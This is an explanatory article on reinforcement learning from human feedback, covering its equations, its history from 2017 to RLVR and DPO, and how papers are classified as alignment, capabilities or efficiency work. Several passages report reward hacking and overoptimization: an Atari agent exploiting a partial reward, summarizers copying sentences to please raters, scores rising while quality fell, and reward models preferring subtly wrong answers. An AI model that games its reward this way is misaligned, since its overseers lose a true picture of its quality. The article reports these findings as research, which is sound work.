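# How conferences and funders classify RLHF research: alignment, capabilities or efficiency

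## RLHF and the categories it is sorted into

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. It is mainly used today in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method began as research on making AI systems follow human wishes, and companies later made it a routine step in building products.

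Papers on RLHF can be classified under AI safety, language models, reinforcement learning (machine learning in which a system learns from rewards), or efficiency if their main result is a saving in computing, depending on who classifies them. University teaching shows the same overlap. *The Post-Training Frontier* (Sharma, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford reinforcement learning course, adapted slides from the university's course on language processing. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as both a technique for studying alignment and a practical way to align deployed systems, and called for a critical look at how the two roles relate.

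RLHF is hard to classify partly because its mathematics works the same way whatever quality people judged in their comparisons.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. All later training is called post-training, and RLHF is one part of it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the effect of post-training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a model with no post-training, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, answered in two sentences.

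Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. This teaches it to respond to a question instead of continuing the text. But good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct version to write down.

**Human comparisons.** Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers next show raters two answers to the same prompt and record which they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, but the comparison alone does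 not show why. The rater may have cared about accuracy or may have liked the caution.

**The reward model.** Developers then train a model to give every answer a numerical score, such that winners tend to score above losers. They usually build this reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that produces a single number. The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

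$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left side is the probability $P$ that a rater prefers $y_A$ to $y_B$, given $x$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number $z$ into a value between 0 and 1, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718.

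If answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100, since $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

To fit the scores, developers minimize a penalty called the loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the answer the rater chose and $y^-$ is the other answer. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. A surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward.

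The predictions can be accurate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, compared score differences with people's actual choices. Reward models trained only on judgements of helpfulness followed the predicted curve closely. The formula is still a simplification because it assumes one hidden scale of quality. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that real preferences are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

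**Optimization with a penalty.** In the last step the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

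The language model in training, $\pi$, assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a fixed copy from before this step. $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and then over the model's answers. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the new model's answers, and equals zero when the probabilities haven't changed. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change.

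Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only an approximation. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model can drift towards answers that exploit errors in the scoring but are no better. The penalty also preserves variety, because the model could otherwise get the highest average score by giving the single top-scoring answer every time.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the trained model favor higher-scoring answers more strongly. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the starting model was equally likely to give answers A and B, with their scores of 1.2 and 0.2, then $\beta = 1$ makes A 2.7 times as likely as B. At $\beta = 0.5$ the ratio is 7.4, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000.

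### One formula, three sets of labels

Neither equation contains a term for the quality that raters compared. In an invented example, a user with £2,000 asks for the chance of doubling it by betting everything on red at roulette. Answer A gives only the correct figure for a wheel with one zero, which is 18 in 37, or about 48.6 per cent. Answer B puts the chance at 50 per cent and warns the user not to stake money they cannot afford to lose. Three research teams send both answers to raters, but each team gives different instructions. All three teams start from a reward model that scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2.

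| Raters choose the answer that is… | Winner | Loss at the starting scores | What training teaches the score to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| less harmful | B | 1.31 | caution |
| more helpful | A or B, as raters may disagree | 0.31 or 1.31 | usefulness, as these raters see it |
| better at mathematics | A | 0.31 | correct calculation |

All three teams can run identical code. In Lambert's implementation, the loss is one line that takes only the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The optimization step then increases whatever the scores have come to measure, so an observer who saw only the algorithm could not tell the safety project from the mathematics project.

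Real projects come close to this experiment. Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers two nearly identical screens, one for choosing the more helpful answer and one for trying to provoke bad behaviour and choosing the more harmful answer. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harm. Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other, so the two kinds of label had trained the same kind of model towards opposite judgements.

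Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, went further and collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness on the same pairs of answers. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organized answer that complies wins on helpfulness, while a refusal wins on harmlessness. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness labels and a "cost model" on the harmlessness labels, both on the Bradley-Terry pattern. A high cost score means a more harmful answer, so the optimization step raises reward while keeping cost below a limit. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, later released a dataset of 166,800 comparisons that includes separate labels of this kind.

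Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, lists Step-DPO, which applies preference training to long chains of mathematical reasoning. Human preferences can also be used for purposes other than shaping a system's goals. *RENEW* (2026) uses human comparisons to make a learned simulation of an environment more accurate, without changing the task that an agent in it should pursue.

Early proponents saw this neutrality as an advantage. In a 2018 proposal, Jan Leike and colleagues called the approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", given enough feedback (quoted in Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*).

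One could reasonably object that the three sets of labels differ in more than subject. A sum has a right answer, whereas people turn to preferences when there is none, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar contrast, noting that reasonable raters disagree and may reward length or confidence in a wrong answer. Developers often take advantage of the difference. For reasoning tasks, they may train a model to predict whether each solution is correct, with a loss that needs no pairs, or use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the score. Dai and colleagues also added terms to their cost model's loss so that the model would separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Details like these can hint at a project's purpose, but many papers use the standard equations, which give no such hint.

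The evidence of purpose is therefore mostly in the data: the prompts, the instructions to raters and the choice of answers to compare. If both answers in every pair are equally safe, a reward model cannot learn about safety from the comparisons, however many are labelled. Someone who classifies a paper by its title and abstract may see none of these details.

### Alignment, capabilities and efficiency

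Alignment research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend or value. Capabilities research is meant to make them better at tasks in general. Efficiency research is meant to reach the same result with less computation, memory or data. Each definition depends on the work's purpose, and one project can have more than one purpose.

Alignment and capabilities overlap most in helpfulness. A model that calculates roulette odds correctly has done what the user wanted and has also performed better at a task. Refusing to assist a would-be murderer is easier to classify as alignment, since it makes the model safer without making it more capable. Efficiency research can serve both categories, because a cheaper way to train a reward model lowers the cost of teaching caution and of teaching arithmetic by the same amount.

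Many researchers add to the confusion by using "alignment" as the name of a training stage. Liu and colleagues describe an alignment stage that follows imitation of example answers and covers helpfulness as well as safety. *RLBFF* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on "general alignment benchmarks", namely MT-Bench, WildBench and Arena Hard v2. These test how well a model handles open-ended requests, and a high score on them is not evidence that the model is safe. The word "alignment" in an abstract is therefore weak evidence that a paper belongs with safety research.

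### Four bases for sorting

People who sort papers also differ in what they sort by.

Sorting by **method** groups papers that use the same technique. Raheja and Pochhi sort more than fifty papers this way, on three axes: the formula that links scores to choices, how training keeps a model near its starting point, and whether training uses newly generated answers or a fixed dataset. Their scheme is useful to an engineer choosing an algorithm, but it puts a harm-reduction project and a mathematics project in the same group if they use the same loss.

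Sorting by **purpose** would separate those two projects, but it depends on the motives authors state, and authors have reasons to mention several. Ji and colleagues clearly built their dataset to promote safety research, but the purpose of most papers that improve RLHF in general is less clear.

**Type of contribution** means what a paper adds. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* offers a way to keep training stable. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li et al., 2026) studies how a model should try out unfamiliar answers, a classic reinforcement learning problem. *PILAF* is about which answers to send to raters. All three abstracts mention alignment, but someone sorting by contribution could file the papers under optimization, reinforcement learning and data collection, respectively.

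Sorting research by **effect** requires measuring the trained model, and the results may not match the researchers' aims. Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to match or exceed the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 on the chat tests above, at under 5 per cent of their running cost. Judged by its effects, the work could be classified as both capabilities and efficiency research, but the researchers describe it as aligning a model.

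*Safe RLHF* can be classified very differently depending on which of the four bases is used. Its method is constrained reinforcement learning, and its stated purpose is to balance safety with performance. It contributes an algorithm, data and code. Its measured effect was a model that human evaluators judged both more helpful and less harmful than the one the team started from.

Conferences reduce such differences to a few administrative labels. A track is a division of a conference with its own call for papers or its own reviewers, although conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) also use the word for subject areas. A primary area is the one subject category that authors choose when they submit a paper. Keywords are short descriptive terms, and authors can list several. *Safe RLHF*, which appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations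 (ICLR), has four in the submission record reproduced on Longterm Wiki's page about the paper: safe reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, large language model, and AI safety.

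## How RLHF became a standard product technique

Most of the techniques behind RLHF come from outside AI safety. Lambert and colleagues trace the practice of judging a decision by both the value and the probability of its outcomes to *The Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. They follow it through the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that everything in life could be weighed, to Frank Ramsey, who applied it quantitatively in 1931. The term "reward" came from psychologists' studies of animal learning. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers working on control problems developed much of the mathematics for estimating future reward.

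RLHF uses methods built for control problems, where an engineer can usually define success, for instance as completing a movement with the least energy. Lambert and colleagues think preferences fit badly into these methods, because people's preferences drift and a model of them has no explicit best solution. Since 2017 the optimization step has changed less than the source of the score it optimizes. That score was first based on human judgements of simulated robots and now often involves no human judgement.

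### Robots and Atari games

By 2017 researchers had been training agents, programs that act in an environment, on human feedback for most of a decade. In 2009 W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, which learned a reward function from a person's feedback on simple tasks. Patrick Pilarski and colleagues used human feedback in 2011 to train the controller of a prosthesis. Riad Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole runs of an agent's behaviour, but they worked with small problems and assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features they had written by hand. The neural networks that had begun to master video games needed hundreds or thousands of hours of play, and having a person score all of it would have been too expensive.

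*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) greatly reduced the amount of human feedback needed to train an agent. The system showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned to score behaviour by predicting these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula on each clip's total score. The agent trained on the network's scores, so the person had to judge less than 1 per cent of its behaviour. The agent and the network trained at the same time, with the person judging clips of the agent's latest behaviour and the network learning from those judgements.

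For most tasks, the team hired contractors, who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons came close to agents trained on the true reward. The team also tested a program that replaced the person and always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 of the program's choices did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned score was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to reward.

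Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent beat a standard algorithm that had access to the real score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour they had no obvious formula for, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

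When the team collected all its comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The network had learned only part of the goal, and the agent maximized that part. This failure recurred in later work.

The researchers, mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, gave two reasons for the work. The first was that reinforcement learning could do more if people could specify goals such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which nobody can easily write a reward function. The second was recent concern about misalignment between human values and the objectives of AI systems. They wrote that communicating our real objectives would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". They described what they had achieved mainly in terms of cost. They had cut the human interaction needed by roughly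 three orders of magnitude, so that an Atari run took about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and about $25 of computing. Someone could defensibly classify the paper as alignment research by its purpose or as efficiency research by its contribution.

### From copied sentences to good summaries

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and added the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Raters saw four continuations of a passage from a book and picked the most cheerful or the most vividly descriptive. Once the model had been trained on 5,000 such choices per style, raters preferred its text to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for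 description.

Summarization was harder. Training on 60,000 judgements produced models that the team called "smart copiers". The model copied whole sentences 98 per cent of the time when summarizing news articles and 71 per cent of the time when summarizing Reddit posts. Raters still preferred its summaries to ones written by people, by 84 to 16 per cent for news and 96 to 4 for Reddit. The researchers didn't believe this result. The model had learned what the raters rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. They had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that raters were checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

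A bug during the project showed that the method optimizes for whatever the reward favors. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only that, in fluent English, whatever the prompt.

Ziegler and colleagues described their subject as "important both from a capability and safety perspective". On the capability side, they argued that imitating human text does not teach a model to correct the mistakes it makes when writing its own, and that training a model to maximize automatic measures of quality can make its text worse. On the safety side, they pointed to proposals for supervising advanced AI that need people and machines to communicate in ordinary language, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge. This is an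 unusually direct statement of the overlap, made before any large commercial use of the method.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to improve the quality of raters' judgements. They sent work to raters in large batches, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the results. Raters agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73 per cent). They collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

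The smaller model's summaries beat the human-written ones in 61 per cent of comparisons, while those of a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43 per cent. Some of the advantage came from the models trained on comparisons writing longer summaries, but after correcting for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65 per cent of the time. A bigger limitation is that the training set took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the team could not put the same effort into having people write good summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that the whole procedure worked, but not how much of the gain came from using comparisons.

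Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effects of too much optimization. They trained a series of models against one reward model, with progressively weaker penalties. Summaries improved at first, then got worse while their predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, higher scores went with summaries that people liked less, the same failure as in Pong.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" describes a partly long-term motive. An invented fact in a summary is easy to spot and does little damage, but the researchers expected the errors of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. They also wrote that the method would suit any task where people can compare outputs, including dialogue, translation and music. Companies later made use of that generality.

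### InstructGPT

GPT-3, which OpenAI sold to developers through an online interface, continued whatever text it was given. Customers had to phrase a request so that the output they wanted was the most likely continuation. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave the example of asking the model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might respond with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, the new model, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

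The method behind it appears in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a project of OpenAI's Alignment team. About 40 contractors did the human work, in three steps:

1. They wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. They ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. One ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, so this was much cheaper than collecting pairs separately. A reward model learned from the rankings.
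3. The model trained against the reward model on a further 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so raters formed their preferences mainly on requests from the company's own market. In the set used for ranking, 46 per cent of prompts asked the model to generate text, 12 per cent were open questions and 11 per cent asked for ideas.

The result that drew the most attention was that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen set of examples to get it to follow instructions. So part of the ability was already in GPT-3 and a good prompt could bring it out, but InstructGPT kept most of its advantage.

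The team checked two of the reasons to doubt such a comparison. Customers had written many of the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could favour it, but results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as raters who had produced some. The test measured whether people liked the answers to ordinary requests, so it cannot show that the small model knew more or reasoned better than the large one.

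InstructGPT's safety results were mixed. In tasks where answers should contain only information from the prompt, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it was no less biased. When asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. Ouyang and colleagues had asked raters to put helpfulness first during training, and wrote that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that they followed harmful requests.

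The InstructGPT paper presented the work as alignment research tested with real customers, after years of theory and toy problems. Training the largest InstructGPT model with reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. The researchers judged alignment a better investment than a bigger model, at least for their customers' tasks at the time. Companies had long tuned models on human data before selling them, and a footnote distinguishes InstructGPT from that practice only by its purpose. Those companies wanted good performance on a specific use, the researchers wrote, "rather than advancing the alignment of general-purpose ML models".

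OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its interface in January 2022. Axios reported the change and added that the model was "far from fully aligned".

### Anthropic's assistant

In April 2022 Bai and colleagues published Anthropic's version of RLHF, which used separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. Unlike InstructGPT, it also trained for harmlessness and skipped the step in which people write example answers. Crowdworkers decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time, which the team called poor.

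The project's main practical novelty was speed. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained their models roughly once a week on fresh comparisons and gave the new versions to the crowdworkers, who then judged better answers than before. Companies improve products in much the same way. The first round of data had nearly equal numbers of comparisons for helpfulness and harm, but later rounds added 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harm. The final collection therefore had well over twice as many comparisons for helpfulness as for harm.

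Anthropic called the procedure "alignment training" and asked whether it made models less capable. For large models, its answer was "an almost-categorical no". The team found, for example, that training on ordinary conversation made models that had already learned from code better at programming. It concluded that aligned models would be easier to use and deploy, so companies had little reason to release any other kind. If that is right, even a laboratory with no interest in safety would adopt the method.

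In the study by Bai and colleagues, researchers wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance, and the other gave a detailed explanation with subtle errors, including the wrong number of electors. The reward models scored the wrong explanation much higher. Bai and colleagues concluded that training no longer discourages errors once they are subtle enough for raters to miss, and suggested that honesty might need other techniques.

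Anthropic soon began to replace some of the human judgements with feedback from an AI model. *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) started from assistants trained with human comparisons of helpfulness alone, and used AI feedback to train them to be harmless.

### ChatGPT and the other laboratories

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) says it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slightly different data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted to dialogue. Other trainers ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used these rankings to train the reward model. The company started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished its initial training in early 2022.

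Little of this was new to researchers. Developers had been able to use similar models for months, and the public now got a chat window and a model that behaved well in it. OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", so by its own account the method was a safety measure. For users, it also made the product pleasant to talk to. In the announcement, OpenAI traced some of the chatbot's annoying habits to RLHF too. The model became wordy, for example, because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

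Other companies were already using RLHF. Lambert and colleagues list two DeepMind projects from 2022, one that used it to reduce harm and one that used it to make answers more accurate. They also list Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 among the chat models trained with RLHF by 2023. According to Bai and colleagues, Google used human ratings to train its earlier LaMDA model for safe and grounded conversation, but without reinforcement learning.

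As RLHF spread, laboratories published their work on it less consistently. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that laboratories often cited reward models as central to performance but had rarely released them or evaluated them rigorously. Outside researchers turned to cheaper substitutes such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) described preference training of language models as combining two older lines of work, reinforcement learning for text and learning from human preferences. It did not list alignment research as a source. Researchers still dispute whether RLHF did more for safety or for the pace of AI development.

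### From judged answers to checked answers

OpenAI said in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote confident nonsense, partly because during reinforcement learning "there's currently no source of truth". More human feedback could not easily solve this problem, because a reward model can only predict what raters will like.

Some tasks do have a source of truth. A program can compare the final line of a calculation with the known answer, or run a piece of code and see whether it passes its tests. RLVR puts such a check where the reward model used to be:

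$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the check accepts answer } y \text{ to prompt } x\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Developers can leave the rest of the objective unchanged, including the penalty, and nobody has to compare answers. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. A model that initially gets a problem right 20 per cent of the time would be right about 40 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$, and almost always with $\beta = 0.1$.

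In practice, training has to search for that optimum by trial and error. In one widely used procedure, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's score is the number of standard deviations its reward falls above or below the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds occasionally.

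The change became visible in late 2024. In September OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In November the Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 and gave RLVR its name. Its developers trained the model first to imitate good answers, then with DPO on comparisons, and finally with RLVR on mathematics and instruction-following tasks that a program can check. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from a base model using only automatic checks, without human examples or preferences. Training raised R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

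R1-Zero's output also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek changed the training for R1. It added written examples and a later round of reinforcement learning in which reward models trained on preferences scored helpfulness and harmlessness. Most of the gains in reasoning, however, came from parts of the training that didn't use preferences.

Lambert and colleagues had pointed out that reinforcement learning's great successes came in games and physical control, where success is clearly defined. RLVR moved the method back towards such tasks, since a mathematics problem with a known answer is much closer to them than a conversation is. Training a model to solve more competition problems is capabilities research, and the safety motive of 2017 has no obvious part in it.

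Post-training in 2026 still draws on these three sources of instruction, namely examples to imitate, preferences and automatic checks. Developers vary the order and repeat stages, and the sources are getting harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues' RLBFF, for instance, turns people's written feedback into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the information in an answer is accurate, and trains a reward model to answer them. People supply the judgements, as in RLHF, but the language model receives them in a form closer to an automatic check.

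### Two changes of vocabulary

The researchers who developed RLHF used "alignment" and its relatives throughout, for a target that moved.

| Year | Source | Wording | What it described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | "misalignment" | The gap between human values and the objectives of reinforcement learning systems |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | "misalignment" | The gap between imitating human text and producing good text, as well as long-term risk |
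| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | "not aligned with their users" | Models whose answers are untruthful, toxic or simply unhelpful |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | "alignment training" | RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness |
| 2023 | *Direct Preference Optimization* | "alignment with user intent" | Something that training on instructions improves, along with task performance |

InstructGPT is the best candidate for the turning point. Ouyang and colleagues recognized that "alignment" was ambiguous and defined it as acting in accordance with the user's intentions, which they made practical by asking for models that are helpful, honest and harmless. They also warned that they had aligned GPT-3 to their raters' preferences and their own, not to "human values" in any broad sense. But their main measure was how often raters preferred an answer, which in practice meant how well the model followed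 instructions. Later authors could use both the measure and the term "alignment" without repeating the warnings.

Other researchers had been teaching models to follow instructions under a different name. Ouyang and colleagues described this work as research on generalization across tasks. They compared InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two public collections of tasks phrased as instructions, and raters preferred InstructGPT 78 and 79 per cent of the time. Both kinds of work aimed at much the same behaviour, and it would have been hard to tell from the finished models which had come from alignment research.

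"Post-training" names a stage of development without implying a purpose. For a while companies used the term together with "alignment". OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 refers to a "post-training alignment process". Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 divided model development into pre-training and post-training, and kept "align" as a verb for part of post-training. The title of the Tülu 3 paper includes "post-training". RLVR probably hastened the change in terminology, since few people would describe checking answers to maths problems as instilling values.

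Some papers, such as Liu and colleagues' survey, still follow the older usage, but a search for "alignment" in paper titles may now miss safety work that its authors classified as post-training.

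## Preference-learning research as efficiency work

The word "alignment" can also be misleading. Many papers with it in the title or abstract contribute a training procedure that makes preference learning, meaning any training on comparisons between answers, more efficient or more stable.

Part of the reason is that researchers use "alignment" as the name of a training stage, which anyone can improve. But they also ran into cost and instability every day. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) begins with the need for helpful and harmless systems, then criticizes RLHF for its computing demands and unstable training. Raheja and Pochhi open with "safe and beneficial AI deployment", then give engineers a guide to choosing an algorithm.

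### What made RLHF expensive

For the optimization step, most early projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient RLHF*, list the four language models that the usual set-up keeps in memory:

- the actor, which is the model in training
- the reference model, which is frozen
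- the reward model, also frozen
- the critic, a second model in training, which estimates the score the actor can expect, so that the algorithm can tell whether an answer did better than usual

In each round, the actor generates answers, the other three models process them, and then the actor and the critic are updated. *ReaL* (2024), which describes a system for speeding up this loop, counts six operations per round.

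Santacroce and colleagues at Microsoft reported that PPO uses over three times as much memory as training on example answers, and called this infeasible for most practitioners. They did not run the full version because it cost too much. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most models described as "aligned" had only learned to imitate good answers.

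### Deriving DPO

DPO does without the reward model and the critic, thanks to some algebra on the penalized objective that RLHF already used. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so the reward and the penalty fit under one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

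$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for an answer, scaled up if the answer scores well. These scaled values do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each by their sum, $Z(x)$, makes them so:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

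The quantity to minimize is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})-\log Z(x)$, averaged over prompts. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and the scores but not on $\pi$, so training can reduce only the divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the optimal model.

Researchers knew this formula before DPO but could do little with it, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give. *Direct Preference Optimization* turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives:

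$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Two answers to the same prompt have the same $\beta\log Z(x)$ in their scores, so it cancels from the difference that the Bradley-Terry formula uses. What remains is a prediction of the rater's choice that involves only the two language models. Putting the model in training in place of the unknown $\pi^{*}$, and penalizing wrong predictions just as for a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

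$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

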